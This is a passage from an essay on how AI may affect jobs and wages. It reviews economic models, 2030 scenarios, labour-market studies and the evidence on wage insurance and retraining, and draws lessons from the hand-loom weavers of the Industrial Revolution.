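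Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for continued economic growth, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Firms may leave some supplementary work to people, but only because people's wages are too low to justify using computers.

He nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. If a small group moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn the old wage there. So if the market is efficient, workers' total earnings outside the zone cannot be lower.

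This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh because the two models start from different economies. The economy that Restrepo uses for comparison has no computing power, and human skill is its only scarce input. The people in his zone can therefore carry on without renting anything. Real workers also need land, buildings and machines, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, though he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with high wages because capital is plentiful and some tasks need people, and they then lose that advantage. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, concludes that full automation would lower labour's share of income but that wages could rise or fall.

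Restrepo's result also concerns total wages, so a particular group can still lose. If computing power limits automation, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. When AI takes over the last task that a skill is good for, pay for that skill drops suddenly. Ricardo likewise described machines that raised a country's net income while workers lost their jobs.

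### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Jones wrote their 2026 paper with McCrory and two other colleagues at Anthropic. They use a much shorter horizon and count only the effects of AI on cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the United States, 62 per cent of workers hold such jobs. The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them.

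| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), American GDP reaches $33.6 trillion in January 2030 without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one.

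In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34 per cent higher.

These results depend heavily on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors provide 3 per cent more capital for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting it. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is then 1.9 per cent higher than without AI. If investors provided unlimited capital at the old price, workers would receive the whole gain, and the wage would be 5.5 per cent higher. By the paper's approximate formula, the average wage would fall if investors provided less than about 1.3 per cent more capital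 for each 1 per cent rise in price in the substantial scenario, or less than about 1 per cent more in the extreme one, because owners of capital would then take more than the whole gain. The threshold is higher in the substantial scenario because AI saves less on each task it takes over.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at past rates would supply less than the 3 they assume. They defend the assumption by arguing that investors around the world can finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build. The assumption matters beyond the arithmetic because Allen blamed Engels' pause on a shortage of capital.

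How many people stay out of work for long depends on how easily they can change occupation. In 2010–19, 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work, but only 10 per cent of managers and professionals did. The modest scenario assumes that switching is as hard as usual, and the extreme one assumes that it is about four times as hard. Nobody can yet estimate well how hard switching will be, because AI has not displaced enough people.

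Some simplifications make the model understate the harm to displaced workers. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, although the paper cites studies in which displaced workers lost 10 to 20 per cent of their pay. The model also leaves out job losses caused by unemployed people spending less. It may understate how much AI changes by 2030, because it excludes robots and some ways AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic sells AI, and Restrepo sits on its economic advisory council, but the inputs are public and readers can change them in an online version.

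Economists at Goldman Sachs expect more displacement than in the modest scenario, and an easy recovery from it. Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026) summarises a forecast by the bank's Joseph Briggs that AI will displace about 15 million American workers, or 9 per cent, over ten years. He expects new jobs to absorb them all and unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. This is a quantified version of McCulloch's reabsorption argument, and it depends on about 1.5 million displaced people finding other work every year.

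### What labour-market studies have found

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found early signs of harm to young workers. They compared age groups in occupations with different exposure to AI, using records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The comparison accounts for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and affected the number of jobs rather than pay.

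In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and also used differences in whether employers encouraged chatbot use. They found no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time.

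The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet. Some of the change had begun before ChatGPT came out.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The main Danish comparison follows people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss graduates who were never hired. The Yale measure covers the whole workforce, and workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are a small part of it. The studies also cover different years, and the Danish data end before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

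It is harder to say whether AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly address this problem by comparing young and older workers within the same firms. But employers who need fewer staff for any reason often stop hiring beginners first, so the comparison does not establish that AI was the cause. The fall in hand-loom weavers' pay before 1820 is similarly hard to attribute to machines, because there were still few power looms.

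Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expects entry-level jobs to suffer. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026), McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market. Unemployment was about 4.1 per cent that September. Korinek and colleagues point out that such figures fit both their modest scenario and the start of their extreme one, because their scenarios hardly diverge before 2028.

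### How forecasts of AI have fared

Each of these models needs an estimate of what AI will be able to do, and even good forecasters' estimates can be too low. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress on some tests of AI's abilities. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, 39 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 per cent thought it never would. With the median answers to the whole survey as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

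Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla expected AI to replace 80 per cent of jobs by 2030, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years. Those dates have not arrived, and employment has so far moved little in that direction.

The models multiply capability by adoption, so someone can forecast capability correctly and still be wrong about jobs. In mid-2026 AI affected an estimated 14 per cent of tasks and did a tenth of the work on them. If capability doubled and adoption did not change, AI would do 2.8 per cent of all work instead of 1.4. McCrory said that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but that large firms first have to reorganise their data and give AI enough background information.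 Faster progress than forecasters expected is therefore a good reason to raise estimates of what AI can do, but it is little help in estimating how many new tasks will appear or how quickly a displaced manager will find another job.

### Autor, Gimbel and Korinek

The economists Gimbel, Korinek and David Autor of MIT debated their differing expectations about AI and jobs in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 June 2026. Autor argued that technology has always created new work as well as automating old work. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as doubting that human judgement, empathy and know-how will come to have "no economic value". In terms of the task model, he expects new tasks to keep appearing. If he is right, governments should mainly help people learn the skills the new work requires.

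In his models, Korinek takes the possibility of a collapse in wages much more seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, counts him among "the alarmed", who argue that AI will soon do most white-collar tasks, that employers will adopt it quickly, and that too few new jobs will replace the old ones. The evidence for the first claim is now strong, but the other two remain uncertain. Korinek and his co-authors infer that if AI makes the economy much richer while displacing work, retraining may not be enough, and people may need new kinds of insurance or income that does not depend on a job.

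Gimbel is more concerned with the transition than with where the economy ends up. She told reporters that the pressing question about a technological shock was "how painful is it going to be?" On her view, good data is especially valuable, because a government that notices displacement early can act while it is still small. The Carnegie Endowment also recommends better data, along with trials of training and wage insurance, as policies that make sense whoever turns out to be right.

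Economists also disagree about how much compensation the country could afford. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the total pay of cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take about 9 per cent of GDP, and say compensation for technological change on this scale has no precedent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too gloomy. He argues that labour would receive a smaller share of a much larger economy, so its total income would be almost the same as before (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and that much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses. He adds that American unemployment benefits rose to about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain once paid slave owners roughly 5 per cent. Gillon cited this £20 million grant in Parliament when he asked for the same sum for the weavers.

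Tabarrok also proposes moving taxes from wages to consumption. With labour's share at 45 per cent, shifting taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75 per cent of GDP. But an electrician whose pay had risen by a third would also benefit, while an unemployed analyst would gain nothing. Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed would still need payments. A further weakness of his reliance on retirement is that it takes about ten years to have much effect. He ran the Anthropic model over that period, although it is meant to run only to 2030, largely because it leaves out robots.

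Others want to change who receives the income from AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. McCrory has raised the idea of a tax on AI use, similar to a carbon tax, to discourage firms from automating too much.

Acemoglu and Johnson draw a different lesson from the hand-loom weavers. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* summarises their view that workers need bargaining power as well as new tasks to share in the gains. The task models described here leave out bargaining power. They assume competitive markets in which workers earn what they add to output, apart from some delay in adjusting pay. A union or a minimum wage could change how firms and workers divide the gains from AI, but these models cannot show by how much.

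## Questions to put to a confident economic model, applied to AI

Economists and politicians made several kinds of mistake about the hand-loom weavers, and people who argue about AI could repeat all of them. Six questions about an economic model would help catch these mistakes. An episode from the weavers' time or the century after shows why each question matters.

1. What does the economist hold fixed, and who could change it? The Treasury argued in the 1920s that public works could not add to employment, but the limit on credit came from a gold standard that the government had itself restored in 1925.
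2. Is the claim an identity or a cause? The average wage always equals total wages divided by the number of workers. McCulloch treated this sum as an explanation of wages, until Longe pointed out that employers hire to fill orders, so the total can change.
3. How long does the promised recovery take, and who bears the wait? Ricardo wrote that savings from machinery would "soon" create a larger fund for wages. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, believe that labourers' wages did catch up with productivity, but that by many estimates this took "longer than an average working lifetime".
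4. What observation would count against the claim? Followers of Malthus expected better pay to lead to larger families. If families became smaller, they could say that workers had acquired a higher standard of comfort, so neither result could prove them wrong.
5. Does the policy follow, or does it need a further premise? In 1835 MPs had good reasons to reject a minimum wage for weavers. Most of those reasons did not apply to the grant that Gillon suggested in the same debate, but the weavers got neither.
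6. What does each error cost? When Canning withheld £50,000 for emigration in 1827, he risked leaving more than 1,200 families in a dying trade. If he had paid and trade had fully recovered, the government would have wasted £50,000.

Two opposite claims about AI make good tests. One is that displaced workers will find other jobs and so need no special aid. The other is that wages must fall to the cost of the computing that replaces people, so only a universal income will be enough.

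### "Displaced workers will find other jobs"

People who expect this often accuse their opponents of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. If AI can do the jobs of 100 people out of 1,000, someone who makes this mistake concludes that only 900 jobs are left, and overlooks the work that cheaper goods and higher profits may create elsewhere.

The name probably comes from David Schloss, who wrote about "the Theory of the Lump of Labour" in *The Economic Review* in 1891, in a discussion of piece-work, not machines. According to the blog post *LOMPIGHEID*, he thought workers disliked piece-work because they believed that a man who produced as much as he could was taking jobs from the unemployed. In *If There Is Any Such Thing* (2017), the blogger Sandwichman quotes Schloss's description of the theory, that there is "a certain fixed amount of work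 to be done".

It is less clear how many workers believed this. In 1890 the New York labour bureau asked more than 600 local unions whether they wanted an eight-hour day and why, and none gave a fixed quantity of work as a reason, according to *'I don't have to show you any stinking badges.'* (2016). The same post quotes a tract in defence of the 1834 Poor Law that did argue from "a certain quantity of work to be done". The Scottish church leader and economist Thomas Chalmers had used almost the same words, as *‘A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed’* shows. Even Thornton, while attacking the wages fund, wrote that the work to be done at any given time was "a fixed quantity", and a reviewer pointed this out (*Thornton Hatches a "Who?* (2014) reprints the passage). Union members may have acted on a belief they never wrote on a form. But the fallacy was at least as common among the educated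 opponents of relief.

The lump-of-labour objection refutes forecasts that count the jobs AI can do and subtract them from the total, but it does not show that the people who lose those jobs will be all right. The American economist Robert Hoxie made this point in 1917, in a passage that *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints. He accepted the economists' answer for society as a whole and in the long run, but he thought it overlooked the position of particular groups of workers. Philip Wicksteed had explained why in *The Common Sense of Political Economy*, where he argued that each group gains when society is rich in everything except what that group supplies. A programmer can therefore believe that AI will create plenty of work and still expect cheap software to lower his own pay.

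The objection also does not show that people will do the new work. In June 1821 Ricardo wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor". This would be true even if the amount of work were unlimited.

The claim that workers will find other jobs depends on how much work people can still do better or more cheaply than machines. Its supporters assume that this work will grow about as fast as AI takes over other work. AI companies have the most influence over whether this happens, and they are trying to build systems that can do nearly everything.

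The claim is also nearly true by definition if any job counts, because most people can find some work at low enough pay. Hand-loom weavers stayed employed for decades on those terms. A useful version has to include what displaced workers will earn. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) followed Americans who lost their jobs in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, mostly in mass layoffs. Among those aged 47 to 53, only about 60 per cent were working four years later, and as a group they earned slightly more than half of what they had earned before. The Hamilton Project, an American policy group, estimates that long-serving workers typically lose 15 to 25 per cent of yearly earnings for the rest of their careers, or about $220,000 in all.

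The workers AI displaces may be better able than average to cope. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 37.1 million American workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers have an above-average capacity to manage a change of job, and the other 10.6 million are not.

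Low unemployment would not be enough to confirm the claim that workers will adjust, since people may have taken worse jobs or stopped looking. What displaced workers earn after several years, and whether employers still hire beginners, would be better evidence. The signs on hiring have worsened. According to the newsletter Work Shift, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 19 per cent in relative terms by the summer of 2026, up from the 13 per cent Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported, though the researchers could not establish that AI was the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Someone who is confident that workers will adjust should be willing to say how large such a gap would have to be, and how long it would have to last, to change their mind.

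Even if all displaced workers eventually find good jobs, they may need help in the meantime. The think tank Third Way expects AI to bring disruption rather than permanent job loss, yet it wants a federal wage insurance scheme, as The Hill reports. Concluding that workers need no aid because they will find work requires assuming that the wait is too short to matter or that aid would not work.

### Does wage insurance work?

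Researchers can test whether aid works. Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a new one at lower pay. From 2009 the United States offered it to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It was part of a larger programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which mainly paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits. For up to two years, a worker's income in the new job was

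new wage + ½ × (old wage − new wage)

Someone who had earned $50,000 a year and took a job at $40,000 received another $5,000 a year. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

The scheme could have been futile, if people would have found the same jobs just as quickly without it, or perverse, if it encouraged them to settle for bad jobs that they still held when the payments stopped. Hyman and colleagues tested this by comparing workers just over 50 with otherwise very similar workers just under 50. They linked applications for trade assistance to official earnings records for 76,500 workers.

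Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To allow for this, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose applications for trade assistance the Labor Department had denied. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so a fall in their employment at 50 would reflect the disability rules alone. The table gives the jump at age 50, measured two years after people lost their jobs.

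| | Application approved | Application denied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of old earnings replaced | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |

Over the first two years, wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. This effect faded to nothing after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers who just missed the age limit, who earned an average of $68,630. They gained by returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people ended up in worse jobs, but they also did not move into the growing industries that some supporters had hoped they would enter.

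The scheme also appears to have paid for itself. Payments and administration cost roughly $3,100 per eligible worker, and the government gained about $10,800 from extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

Almost half of the estimated effect on employment comes from a fall in employment among workers whose applications were denied. If something other than disability benefits caused that fall, the estimate is too large. But employment rose 8.8 points among workers whose applications were approved, and the scheme still saved money when only that rise is counted.

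The study cannot rule out one version of the old futility argument, that a subsidised worker may take a job someone else would have got, because it would count the gain and miss the loss. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people newly claiming unemployment benefit were eligible, so such losses would have been spread too thinly to notice. Some crowding out is likely, particularly in a slump, and a much larger scheme might also affect the wages that firms offer. But other workers' losses could offset the whole gain only if the number of jobs were fixed. That assumption is the lump-of-labour fallacy, so anyone who accuses people who fear AI of it cannot consistently use it to reject wage insurance.

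Results elsewhere have been weaker. A more generous subsidy in five Canadian cities had modest effects, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. More than 40 per cent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that. In Germany, people had to apply before they started the new job, and few took part. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and retraining may have had similar long-run effects.

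The American scheme would need large changes before it could help many people displaced by AI. Its $50,000 limit would exclude a lot of professionals. Officials also had to decide whether trade had caused each layoff, and they already found it hard to separate trade from automation. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that trade assistance failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, and only about 30,000 people received wage insurance payments between 2009 and 2021. Above all, wage insurance pays nothing until someone finds a job, so it suits a world where displaced workers can find other work at lower pay, as people who expect easy adjustment usually predict.

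### Does retraining work?

The evidence on retraining is less encouraging. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff's review of 56 randomised American studies. Offering someone a training place raised the chance of employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The extra earnings would take thirteen years to match the cost. Training does help on average, so the strict futility claim is false, but the effect is so small that retraining of this kind could not do much about mass unemployment.

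A few programmes do far better. They work with employers in a growing industry, choose applicants carefully and place them in jobs. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used tax records to predict what each trainee would have earned without training, and checked their method against 37 randomised trials, in which the effect on yearly earnings ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303. Year Up United, one of the better programmes, added $9,627 a year in a trial of 2013–14. They estimate that it added $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 and $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, and that the gains varied widely between cities. The best programmes were still raising earnings 10 to 15 years later, even though most trainees had changed jobs. Chetty has an interest in the result because he runs an organisation that invests in training programmes,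 but the method's agreement with the trials is hard to dismiss.

This is hard to do on a large scale. Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to copy the best programmes often failed, partly because it takes years to build relationships with employers. In the main federal programme, by contrast, only about 5 per cent of participants received any retraining, according to Jacobs and Canedy's *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), which examined 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. Of those with usable records, 45 per cent went back to their old industry and 27 per cent to their old occupation. These figures have no comparison group and leave out people who did not find work, so they probably overstate the programme's success.

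People who do get training may benefit more than this suggests. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared trainees in the same federal programme with similar people who received only help with finding a job. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–24, mostly because they moved into less exposed work. The people who chose training may have been more determined than those who did not, which would inflate the estimate. The gain also depends on the availability of jobs less exposed to AI, and AI could reduce their number.

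### "Wages must fall to the cost of computing"

The opposite claim, that wages must fall, starts from the premise, as in Restrepo's model, that no firm will pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. This is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open what the computing costs. If an hour of accounting took $150 of computing instead of $15, computers would not yet threaten an accountant who earned $60 an hour. To conclude that wages must fall, one also has to show that computing will be cheaper than people and that customers will regard the two services as the same.

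Even Restrepo expects workers as a group to gain, though wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Besides reserving some jobs for people, governments could tax computing. A tax that doubled the price of computing would raise the limit on the accountant's pay from $15 to $30, but everyone would pay more for accounting.

Most versions of the claim give no date, which makes them hard to test. The best evidence for it would be falling pay in occupations where AI already does the work well and cheaply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a fall in young people's employment but not in their pay, which counts a little against the claim, though wages often adjust slowly. Anyone who expects a collapse should name the occupations where it will come first, and roughly when.

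A universal income also needs more justification than a forecast of low wages. Suppose a government has $4 million a year to help a community of 1,000 people. If AI has displaced 100 of them, it can pay everyone $4,000 or the displaced $40,000 each, so a universal payment is a poor way to help when losses are concentrated. If AI has cut almost everyone's wages, a universal payment makes much more sense because there is little point in checking who qualifies. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and so favors targeted policies. Even after a general collapse in wages, a universal income would not be the only option, because a government could instead give people shares in the companies that own the computers, or provide more services free.

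An error in either direction could do great harm. A country that introduced a generous universal income too early would need much higher taxes and could have less money for the people who had lost their jobs. If it dismissed the danger instead, most of its people could be left with neither wages nor property to live on, and little bargaining power to demand a share. Wage insurance and better training would cost much less if they proved unnecessary. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by Work Shift, argues that if governments reform education and training early and the shock proves small, "we have spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway".

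### Limits of the comparison with the weavers

Modern economists test their models far more carefully than McCulloch or Senior did. Nobody in 1834 could have compared parishes as Boyer did, let alone run 37 randomised trials. But economists with excellent statistics can still make mistakes. Hyman and colleagues note that competition from Chinese imports hurt American workers more than many economists had expected. Data on earlier machines may also be a poor guide to a machine that can learn the new jobs as well as the old ones.

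Economists also disagree more openly than McCulloch would have wanted. Lichtenberg presented the July 2026 assessment by McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as a rebuttal of a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive. Politicians now have no good reason to believe that economists all agree, though they can still choose the economist whose view suits them.

Displaced workers no longer have to choose between the workhouse and hunger. Most American states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, compared with 15 in the British scheme of 1911, and many European countries pay for longer. A wrong prediction of easy adjustment would therefore do less harm today than it did to the weavers. But protection can also disappear, as it did in 2022 when Trade Adjustment Assistance ended, along with its wage insurance, which had worked well.

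The largest difference may be AI itself. The power loom could only weave, and it took decades to replace the weavers. *Who Pays for the Journey?* (Kajala, Eggar and Weisburgh) reports that more than 250 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 saying that AI could bring a larger change than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) instead draws the comforting lesson from history that technology makes lives better. The weavers' experience cannot settle this disagreement, because it is more useful as a record of how people reasoned badly about machines than as a forecast of what the next one will do.

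### Bad policy without theory

Despite this history, governments have reason to consult economic theory. Parliament kept the Corn Laws for three decades against the advice of most leading economists, and weavers paid more for bread as a result. The supporters of Fielden's bill knew the weavers well and wanted to help them, but Bowring asked how employers would respond, and so saw that the bill could speed up the spread of the power loom.

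Retraining, the most popular proposal for dealing with job losses from AI, is a modern example. Jacobs and Canedy call the contrast between the enthusiasm for it and the evidence "striking". If firms have stopped hiring beginners because they need fewer of them, training more beginners mainly changes who gets the remaining jobs. Lipson makes the same point and recommends that governments first work out whether young people lack skills, cannot find the right employer, cost too much or face a shortage of jobs.

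Theory also helped to explain why wage insurance worked. In the standard model of job search, a subsidy for low-paid work makes people look harder and accept offers sooner. Being less choosy can leave them in worse jobs, but returning sooner can make up for this, because employers in the model make worse offers to people who have been out of work for a long time. When Hyman and colleagues put realistic numbers into such a model, it predicted almost no loss of pay in the new job, which is what they had found in the earnings records.
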